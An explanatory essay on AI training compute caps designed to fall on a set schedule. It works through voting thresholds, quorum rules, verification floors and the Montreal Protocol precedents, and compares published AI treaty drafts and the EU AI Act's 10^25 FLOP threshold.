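# AI Compute Caps That Fall by Default, with One-Way Expert Review

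## What is a compute cap, and why would it have to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training above the limit would be illegal unless the law made an exemption. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI include a cap because their drafters fear that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. No country or international agreement has a cap in force.

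A fixed compute cap gets weaker with time. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so the best model the law permits becomes more capable every year. One answer is a cap that falls on a timetable, with a panel of experts who can speed up the fall more easily than they can slow it down.

### What the cap counts

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, named after the format in which computers store most of the numbers involved. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

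FLOP, an amount of compute, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand of these chips a little over five weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed.

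*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two main ways to work out the total for a given model. One starts from the hardware (how many chips, how fast, for how long), and the other starts from the model and its parameters. No standard method exists yet. Heim and Koessler argue that small differences in accounting matter little because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year. That reasoning suits a reporting rule better than a ban, because a ban gives developers a strong incentive to stop just below the limit and dispute how their compute is counted.

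There is also disagreement about which operations to count. Training usually begins with one long run on a huge body of data (pre-training), followed by shorter rounds of refinement (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to updating the parameters, with listed exceptions. Counting only pre-training has become harder to justify. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A cap on pre-training alone would still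 let developers improve capability this way.

### Why drafters limit compute and not capability

Compute caps are meant to prevent dangerous AI capabilities, but they limit computation instead of banning those capabilities directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, explains why in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers learn a model's capabilities only once they have trained it, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, it may already be too late to contain it.

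A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, so it can avoid exceeding the cap by accident, and a regulator can refuse permission before the model exists. Outsiders can also check compute, because training at this scale needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can monitor, and the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's methods. A run that uses more compute also generally costs more. The institute estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in its own draft treaty, costs about a million dollars, which is far more than a hobbyist could afford but within the budgets of a great many companies.

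A compute cap is useful only if capability depends on compute. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are measured patterns showing that a model's prediction errors shrink as more compute goes into it. Models with smaller errors tend to be better at most things. But prediction error is only a loose guide to real abilities, and the laws hold only for a given set of training methods and a given quality of data. So a treaty drafter cannot use them to work out how many FLOP it takes to build a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The institute concedes that nobody knows, and it calls its own figure a gamble.

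### A cap prohibits, a threshold triggers duties

Compute thresholds already appear in law, though none of them is a cap. The best known is in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties also apply to providers of open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that meets its obligations may go on to train at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, which a cap of 10^25 would prohibit.

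The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models in the "systemic risk" class got extra questions about their additional duties, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

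In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill with a similar figure passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. These rules, too, would have let developers train models of any size.

### The case against compute as a proxy

The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised this objection in 2024, when governments had just begun to write compute thresholds into law. In Heim and Koessler's summary, she questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that any threshold might quickly become obsolete. A small model with good data and clever methods can outperform a large one without them. A threshold can also catch harmless models that used a lot of compute and miss dangerous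 ones that used little.

Heim and Koessler accept most of the facts but dispute the conclusion. In their view, a compute threshold is an initial filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Slower, more precise tools, such as tests of what the model can do, are then used to determine what the developer must do about it. A filter can be crude as long as it is easy to apply, works early and is hard to dodge. Better measures of risk fall short on these points, since capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and nobody can count a model's users before its release.

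Later evidence partly supports Hooker. Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Newer models gain a good deal from extra computation when answering and from training on other models' output. Developers also update their models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release, and Bengio and colleagues report that more pre-training compute continues to improve models.

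The filter argument only partly justifies a cap, though. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses some time and money on tests and paperwork, but a cap would prevent the model from being built at all. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. They do allow for precautionary compute-based measures, provided regulators can remove them later if they prove unnecessary.

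So the case for a cap has to rest on precaution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. The comparison is persuasive to people who already believe the danger is real. A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely will mostly notice what a cap would give up, and the institute admits that too low a limit would forgo a huge amount of value. It also argues that compute would be a better proxy under its treaty than it is today, because the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. That is plausible, but it depends on enforcing the research restrictions, which are harder to police than the cap.

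### Why a constant cap loosens

Of Hooker's points, the one about obsolescence matters most for a cap, and it can be quantified. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it improves as methods and data improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

*effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference date*

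Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency triples over the following year. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP now produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed, so the same cap permits three times the effective compute. If efficiency triples again in the second year, it permits nine times as much. To keep effective compute where it started, the treaty would have to divide the cap by the efficiency gain, lowering it to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Tripling is realistic, since the institute cites an estimate of about threefold a year and suspects that the recent pace is faster.

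Cheaper or faster chips do not have this effect, because 10^24 operations is the same amount of computation on any machine. Such chips do let more people afford a run at the limit, and they make cheating easier.

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, and a cap on it could stay at the same number. But effective compute is much harder to measure, because someone would have to establish how good each developer's methods and data are. A falling cap on raw compute avoids this problem. Inspectors keep counting operations, which they can do, and the treaty roughly accounts for efficiency gains by lowering the number. The cap cannot keep falling forever, because small runs are harder to detect than large ones. At some point it would reach a verification floor, the lowest level at which inspectors can still catch violations reliably.

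A reporting threshold, unlike a cap, may need to rise. Erben and colleagues think the EU should use its threshold to single out the ten or twenty most advanced models. As the leading developers train with more compute, a threshold that stays at 10^25 catches too many models, so for that purpose it ought to rise. A cap has to keep capability below some level of danger, whatever the leading developers are doing, so it has to fall as methods improve.

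### A schedule, a review, or both

The simplest way to lower a cap is to write dated reductions into the treaty, so that nobody has to agree on anything afterwards. But the drafters must then guess the pace of progress years ahead, and they can be wrong in either direction. If the cap halves every year while efficiency triples, the permitted effective compute still grows by half each year, so the treaty becomes less strict even as the cap falls. If the treaty's other restrictions work and efficiency stops improving, the same schedule cuts the permitted effective compute to an eighth within three years, without any planned gain in safety. There can also be good reasons to raise a cap. Heim and Koessler mention that researchers may find models of a certain size less risky than they feared, and that societies may get better at coping with attacks and failures.

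The other simple remedy is to have experts review the cap at regular intervals and set a new number each time. Experts can take account of what has happened. But a review can stall, as the EU's threshold illustrates. Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and the Commission can start the process without new legislation. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that by April 2026 experts and governments had pressed for a change and the Commission had still not committed to one. The July text has the old number.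 The Commission may have had reasons to wait, since companies also want stable rules. But a panel answerable to rival governments would probably find it harder to act than a single institution with a clear mandate, and with a constant cap, every year of delay would let more capable models through.

The combined design adds a review to the schedule. The cap falls by a set amount on set dates unless a review body, made up of experts or state representatives, decides otherwise. An ordinary majority of that body can make the cap fall faster, but slowing the fall, stopping it or raising the cap takes a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters of the votes.

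No published draft appears to contain this whole combination, whose parts come from separate proposals and older treaties. The design meets Heim and Koessler's condition for precautionary measures because the review body can undo a restriction that proves unnecessary, but only if it has enough votes.

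## How does the combined rule work from one review to the next?

The review body meets once a year. If its members propose no change, or no proposal gets enough votes, the treaty divides the cap in force by a fixed factor. With C for the cap in force and g for the factor, the rule is:

*next cap = C ÷ g, unless a vote changes it*

If members reach no decision, the cap becomes C ÷ g, which is called the reversion point. A simple majority can set the cap below that point, but keeping it at C or raising it requires a supermajority.

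### Three reviews, step by step

Most of the numbers for an example can come from existing drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 members with one vote each. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and countries elect the other ten by region. The draft's cap is 10^24 FLOP, which is strict compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, includes four proposals that name a figure, and these would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

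The example sets g to 3, the yearly efficiency gain assumed in the full text of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a cautious guess about the pace of progress, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Accelerating takes 8 of the 15 votes, and holding or raising takes 10, a two-thirds majority.

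In the first year nobody proposes a change, and the cap falls from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled, developers can still build roughly what they could before.

Suppose that before the second review, a new training method turns out to be far more efficient than anyone expected. Eight members vote for a tenfold cut and seven vote against. Eight votes are enough to pass it, so the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of the 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP that the schedule alone would have set.

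By the third review, some members think the cut went too far. Nine vote to hold the cap where it is, a clear majority but one short of the ten votes needed, so the cap drops to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Review | What members do | New cap (FLOP) | Effective compute, if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Year 1 | No vote | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Year 2 | 8 of 15 vote for a tenfold cut | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 |
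| Year 3 | 9 of 15 vote to hold, and fail | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 |

The last column is calculated as if the new method were a false alarm and efficiency stayed on its usual path. On that assumption, after three years the cap has fallen to about a ninetieth of its starting level, while the permitted effective compute has fallen to a little under a third. The scheduled cuts only offset the efficiency gains, so the fall in effective compute came entirely from the one vote in year 2.

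In the example, the tenfold cut in year 2 replaced the scheduled threefold cut. A rule could instead apply both cuts, and the cap would then have reached 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year earlier. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by requiring every motion to state the new cap in FLOP.

Members may also agree on a direction but not on a number. If three of the eight want a tenfold cut and five want a fivefold one, the order of the motions could decide the result. A fairer method would be a ballot in which each of the 15 members writes down the cap they prefer and the chair ranks the figures from strictest to loosest. If the eighth-strictest figure is below the scheduled cap, that figure becomes the new cap, because eight members want a cap at least that low. If the sixth-strictest figure is above the scheduled cap, that figure becomes the new cap, because ten members want a cap at least that high.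 Otherwise the scheduled cap applies. An ordinary majority rule would always pick the eighth figure, the median, so the supermajority's only effect is to make the sixth-strictest member decisive instead of the eighth when the council considers loosening.

### What counts as loosening

The vote in year 3 failed only because the example counts a hold as loosening. With efficiency tripling, holding the cap at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have raised the permitted effective compute from 3 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23, almost back to its level when the treaty began.

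The vote threshold for a hold matters more to the strength of the rule than any other drafting choice. If a hold needed only a simple majority, eight members could vote for one every year, and the treaty would have a constant cap again. The supermajority would then protect only the ban on raising the cap.

The original 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* is a precedent for the stricter reading. It scheduled a cut in certain chemicals to half their 1986 level, which would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The countries in that majority also had to represent two thirds of total consumption. Keeping the existing limit therefore required the same majority as any other departure from the scheduled cut.

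Under a workable definition, a vote loosens the rule if it leaves the cap higher than the schedule would, regardless of last year's cap. Holding or raising the cap therefore counts as loosening, and so does cutting it more slowly than scheduled, such as dividing it by two in a year when the schedule calls for dividing by three.

The definition also has to cover indirect ways of loosening the cap. Members who can't find ten votes to hold the cap might try to get a carve-out for the training runs they care about, or change how inspectors count FLOP so that fewer operations count towards the limit. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft shows how easily the voting thresholds for these changes can become inconsistent. Its council needs a two-thirds vote to approve a carve-out for, say, medical technology, but only a simple majority to change the cap itself or the technical definitions.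 Eight members could therefore lift the limit for everybody, while exempting a single medical project would take ten. Under a one-way rule, carve-outs and more generous counting methods would both need ten votes.

### What happens after an acceleration

If the tenfold cut passes, the treaty still has to specify how the schedule continues afterward, and there are at least three reasonable options.

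In the example, the schedule continues from the new level, so next year's cap is a third of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty could instead hold the cap at the new level until the original schedule falls below it. The original cap for year 3 was 3.7 × 10^22, which is higher than the new level, so the cap would stay at 3.3 × 10^22 for a year and rejoin the original schedule in year 4. The treaty could also have the acceleration expire after a year unless members renew it. If they didn't, the cap would rise to 3.7 × 10^22.

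| If the schedule ... | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues from the new level | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| waits for the original path | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| returns to the original path when the cut expires | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| had no acceleration | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

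Under either waiting or expiry, the acceleration no longer affects the cap by year 4, so the eight members only brought forward a cut that was already scheduled. If the schedule instead continues from the new level, every later cap is less than a third of what it would have been, until ten members agree to change that. Under waiting, the nine members who wanted a hold in year 3 would have got one without a vote.

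Whether a cut should be lasting or temporary depends on why members voted for it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Such a gain is permanent, so if members respond with a cut and the schedule later returns to its original path, the permitted effective compute ends up about seven times higher than the drafters planned. In that case, the schedule should continue from the new level. A temporary cut is better when members want time to investigate, for example while inspectors test a worrying model.

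Renewing an expiring cut takes eight votes, so eight members can end it by refusing to renew it, whereas undoing a permanent cut takes ten. Expiry therefore lets an ordinary majority reverse any tightening beyond the original schedule, and the one-way rule protects only the schedule itself. That is a large concession, but there is a case for making it. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, half of the ten elected seats come up for election every year, so eight members could pass a permanent cut shortly before some of them leave, and their successors would need ten votes to undo it.

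Both that draft and the one by Scher and colleagues do use expiry for emergencies. The Director-General, who heads the technical staff, can change the cap at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Expiry is easier to defend here because it limits the power of one official and forces the council to take a position quickly. Under the combined rule, an emergency cut would need eight votes within the thirty days to stay in force. An emergency increase should need ten, and it is doubtful that one official should be able to order an increase at all.

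The way a treaty writes its schedule can unintentionally determine whether a cut carries forward to later years. The schedule can be a formula ("divide the current cap by three") or a list of years and numbers. A cut carries forward automatically under a formula, but changing one entry in a list leaves the later entries as they were. The Montreal Protocol's members have made changes of the second kind. For example, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened a limit by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". If the reviewers in the example replaced only the entry for year 2, the entry for year 3 would still be 3.7 × 10^22, and the cap would rise without a vote. A treaty with a list therefore needs a separate clause that forbids any increase without a supermajority.

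Successful holds raise the same problem in reverse. Suppose ten members had voted in year 1 to hold the cap at 10^24. If the schedule continues from there, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^23 in year 2 and stays at three times the original path from then on. If the cap returns to the original path, it drops ninefold in one year, to 1.1 × 10^23, and the hold has only delayed the reduction. The strictest version of the rule would carry accelerations forward but return the cap to the original path after a hold. Developers would probably find a ninefold drop hard to plan for, so a compromise might spread the return over several years.

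### Absences and abstentions

The cap falls to C ÷ g by default, even if a war, a budget dispute or a boycott keeps the council from meeting. This is one of the design's main attractions, but the rules on attendance can weaken it.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft sets the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, at two thirds of the council. That is ten of the 15 members, so any six can prevent a vote by staying away. This gives them no new power over a hold or a raise, since six votes against already defeat either motion. But it also lets them block an acceleration, which is supposed to need only a simple majority. In year 2, seven members opposed the tenfold cut and lost. If six of them had stayed away, only nine members would have been present, and the cap would have fallen no further than the scheduled 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Setting the quorum for accelerations at eight,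 the number of votes such a motion needs anyway, would remove this veto.

The result can also depend on how the chair counts abstentions. The example requires ten votes out of 15 members, however many attend. But the same draft counts only members "present and voting" when the council decides on changes to the cap. On that basis, if ten members attend and all of them vote, seven can approve a hold, which is fewer than half of the full council. In year 3, the hold would have passed if two of the six opponents had abstained, because nine votes out of thirteen is more than two thirds.

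Counting votes as a share of the full membership closes this gap, but it makes every empty seat count as a vote against loosening the cap. A treaty that uses this method should set a deadline for countries to fill vacancies, or governments that like the falling cap will have a reason to delay elections.

### When a new cap takes effect, and what it covers

According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, a decision to adjust the treaty's limits binds all member countries and takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, unless the decision sets a different date.

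Six months is a long time in AI. If efficiency triples in a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in half a year. Developers would also know a cut was coming and could rush to train models under the old cap. A thousand A100 chips at their rated speed need about twelve days for a run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the cap in year 1, so one modest data centre could complete more than a dozen such runs before a delayed cut took effect. The Director-General's emergency power could partly close this gap, since an emergency cut applies immediately. Scheduled cuts need no notice because their dates are known from the start.

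Training runs already under way when the cap falls need a separate rule. If each run is held to the cap in force when it began, developers will start early and train slowly. If the new cap applies at once, some runs will already have exceeded it, and their partly trained models will exist even if the developers stop. A sensible compromise would be to apply the earlier cap but set a deadline for finishing the run.

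The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans training runs, so people could keep using models that were trained legally under an earlier, higher cap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also prohibit possessing or using any AI system above the cap. The difference is small if the cap stays constant, but if it falls, Miotti's wording would make a legal model illegal once the cap dropped below the compute used to train it. Governments would struggle to enforce this because, as Barnett points out, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy of a model has been deleted. A ban on training alone is easier to police, but it leaves early developers with models that newcomers aren't allowed to match. Speeding up the cap's fall also wouldn't remove any model that the earlier cap allowed.

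Other limits in the treaty have to fall along with the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which also limits any further training of models that existed before the treaty, and it requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them. If only the first limit falls, the three soon become inconsistent. In year 2 of the example, a developer could use 10^23 FLOP to improve an old model but only a third as much to train a new one. In year 4, the cap would be 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would be illegal but too small to require reporting. The simplest solution is to define the other limits as fractions of the cap.

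Finally, the treaty must specify whether the schedule stops at the verification floor, which the cap may reach soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the cluster would reach the year 3 cap in about eight days. A floor of 10^22 FLOP would stop the decline in year 4. The cap would then be constant, so every gain in efficiency would in effect loosen it.

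Drafters would also have to decide whether a majority vote to accelerate can take the cap below the floor. If it can, eight members could in principle end almost all legal training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a safeguard for a related system in which AI chips run only the work that an agreed set of rules allows. If those rules expired, the chips would fall back on a restrictive basic set that always permits small computations, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A floor that no ordinary vote can lower would protect small developers and researchers in the same way.

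### Experts alone, or experts and states

The 15 reviewers in the example could be either government representatives or independent experts whose votes are final. The treaty could also have both, with experts proposing changes and governments voting on them.

Experts acting alone would be quickest. They could respond to a new training method within days, and they would presumably understand it better than diplomats. But the level of the cap is only partly a technical matter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would be needed to relax the limits, and gives two reasons why governments might come to disagree with it. Governments may care about different dangers than the council does, such as mass unemployment rather than AI that escapes human control, and they may be more or less cautious overall. They would see such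 a council as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to sign an agreement that included one.

Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits and that the member states agree to them. If they can't agree within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke thinks this guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. Scher and colleagues similarly have a technical body propose changes, which an executive council, at first just the United States and China, can veto. The council's own decisions need consensus, and without it nothing changes.

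Adding a second vote makes every change harder, but a one-way rule needs only loosening to be harder. Suppose the eight reviewers in year 2 are experts, and both the United States and China must approve their proposal. Either government could then block the tenfold cut, and the cap would fall only to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so accelerating would be as hard as winning a unanimous vote. The same requirement would make the rule stricter on loosening, since a hold would need ten experts and both governments.

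The effect of a veto also depends on the schedule. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a constant cap, so a government that blocks every change keeps it at 10^24 FLOP. Under the combined rule, the cap falls by default, and blocking every change lets it fall. A government that wanted larger training runs would then have to win over the others, whereas under the existing draft it could prevent a lower cap with its veto alone.

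This suggests letting the experts speed up the cuts by simple majority, with governments voting only on holds and increases. Tightening would stay fast and loosening difficult, but governments would be bound by cuts they never approved, and large states would probably resist that. Aarne and Petrie expect any major power to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, because other states could otherwise combine against it.

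In a softer version, the experts would decide only how far efficiency had improved since the last review, not how much risk is acceptable. If they found by majority vote that it had risen sevenfold, the treaty would divide the cap by seven instead of three, and governments would decide on any further change. Finke similarly suggests that, when relaxing the limits is considered, experts might judge specific technical problems that governments had chosen in advance. Measuring efficiency is difficult and open to dispute, but governments would accept a finding of fact more easily than a judgement about the future of humanity.

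Where governments vote, they can also require support from more than one bloc. According to the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), an amendment to the Montreal Protocol added a requirement that any vote to adjust the limits win separate majorities among developing countries with special terms under the treaty and among the other members. A compute treaty could adopt this rule for holds and increases, so that no group of allies could loosen the cap alone. If the rule also covered accelerations, a single bloc could prevent them.

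These thresholds would not last if members could change them by an ordinary vote. The nine who lost in year 3 could simply vote to lower the threshold to nine. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft prevents this by making the voting procedures part of the treaty, which the council cannot alter. Changing them requires an amendment, which any single country can block by objecting.

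## Which published proposals come closest?

None of the AI treaty drafts discussed here lowers its cap automatically. The most similar voting system is in an informal set of rules posted on an internet forum. A board of experts can vote to lower the limits, but allowing anyone to exceed the upper limit requires a supermajority of the board and the consent of every government. But the limits rise by default rather than fall.

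Three other drafts set a constant cap of 10^24 FLOP and differ mainly in who may change it. Finke's paper deals with how a compute limit should end.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | Who can tighten | Who can loosen | How the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Cap stays the same | A future agency | The same agency | Agency finds that it can build advanced AI safely |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Cap stays the same | Council majority | Council majority; two thirds for carve-outs | No end date |
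| Scher and colleagues | Cap stays the same | US and China together | US and China together | No end date; suggested safety conditions |
| Online rules | Limits rise daily | Expert board | Expert supermajority and all states, for single runs | Limits rise gradually |
| Finke | Limits end after five years | Not addressed | Member states, by agreement | Agreed safety conditions, or expiry |
| Combined rule | Cap falls | Simple majority | Supermajority | Supermajority raises the cap |

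### Three drafts with a constant cap

Miotti's draft treaty has two limits. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, and above 10^24 FLOP nobody could build or use a model. The draft notes that dangerous AI will take less compute over time, and governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. But it has no voting rule for these meetings. It gives the power to change the limits to an international agency that doesn't exist yet, and members promise only to negotiate its creation. If those negotiations failed, governments could still discuss the upper limit each year, but nobody would have clear power to change it.

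Two provisions soften this. The treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take, but such a ban is hard to apply before a model exists. Members may also impose stricter rules at home, including a tighter compute limit, without asking the others. Few probably would, since their companies would be competing with foreign companies that had a looser limit.

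The same figure of 10^24 can also cover different amounts of training, depending on which operations are counted. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, such as 16-bit or 8-bit, because these are faster. Read literally, the definition would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. The two drafts from 2025 avoid this by counting the higher of the raw number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent.

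The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of its 15-member council raise or lower the cap, but the council votes on changes that the Director-General proposes. A cautious Director-General could therefore make the cap harder to raise by declining to propose increases, and a permissive one could make it harder to lower by declining to propose cuts. Removing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, so a little over a third of the council can keep either one in office until the four-year term ends.

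The emergency power has a clearer default, because an emergency cut lapses after 30 days unless a majority actively supports it. Council members have 24 hours to look for consensus on the cut before they vote.

Developers also benefit if the agency doesn't respond when they apply to train a model. They must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes by giving notice, so this default matters only if its staff are overwhelmed or disorganised, as they easily could be at a new agency facing a rush of applications.

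The draft's *Article XIV* applies similar logic to amendments. If the council recommends one, it passes unless some country rejects it within 90 days.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. It reuses much of the earlier text but gives control to the United States and China. If the Director-General makes an emergency cut to the cap, say from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the cut lasts beyond 30 days only if both governments approve it. Either one can restore the old cap by refusing, so tightening the cap for more than a month is as hard as loosening it.

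Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It stops any one government from raising the cap, but also from lowering a constant cap that efficiency gains are loosening. They also had a reason to make tightening hard, because they worried that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit.

Changes outside emergencies may be easier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that updates the FLOP thresholds as needed, subject to a veto by either government. If so, the technical body could cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year, and each cut would stand unless a government vetoed it. This is the closest the agreement comes to a cap that falls by default. The full text is less clear, because it also describes the technical body as proposing changes and requires consensus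 for the council's own decisions.

The approval of individual runs works differently. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the facility, and silence counts as refusal. Either government could withhold permission from every such run, which would in effect lower the cap a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, without a vote. Both governments would have to agree to lift that block. The agreement therefore already contains a strong one-way rule, though it applies to each run separately and leaves the official cap unchanged. A government that used it broadly would have to expect the other to do the same.

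### A limit that rises by default

The online rules address a different danger, which is that capabilities could jump suddenly if a pause on AI development ends all at once. To prevent this, the rules raise two compute limits by a small amount every day. Inspectors must supervise training above the lower limit, and training above the upper limit is forbidden by default. When someone discovers a more efficient training method, a neutral international board of experts can vote to lower both limits through a fast procedure. The board can also allow a single run above the upper limit if a supermajority finds the safety case convincing and the representatives of all participating states agree.

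The rules give no rate for the daily increase. At a tenth of a percent a day, the limits would rise by about 44% a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, the permitted effective compute would grow more than fourfold annually, and the experts would have to cut the limits by over three quarters every year to keep it level. The supermajority requirement would do little to prevent this, since it applies only to exceptions for particular runs, while the general limit rises without a vote.

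Still, the worry about sudden jumps also applies to the combined rule. After five years of threefold cuts, the cap would be 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If ten of the 15 reviewers then voted to return it to 10^24, the permitted effective compute could grow 243-fold at once. A treaty could avoid this by limiting each increase, for example to a tripling, and requiring a new vote for every step.

The online rules are also unusually strict about how they count compute. A run's total includes the compute used to build any older model the developer is refining and any model that generated the training data. This makes it harder to split one large run into several legal ones, which would suit a falling cap because developers have more reason to split runs as the limit drops.

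### A pause that depends on evidence of danger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold that would trigger audits rather than cap compute. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable; otherwise, development would continue.

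The appeal is that nobody has to give up a model merely because it took a lot of compute. But the institutes would have to find the danger first, and their tests are weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter its results, and that the UK's institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a biology test probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either. Institutes that wait for unambiguous proof of danger may therefore act too late.

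Other proposals would require developers to prove that a model is safe, a requirement that Scholefield and colleagues describe as common in high-risk industries. A default decline is similar because anyone who wants more compute must persuade a supermajority. It is cruder, though, because it applies to every developer, including those with good evidence that their models are harmless.

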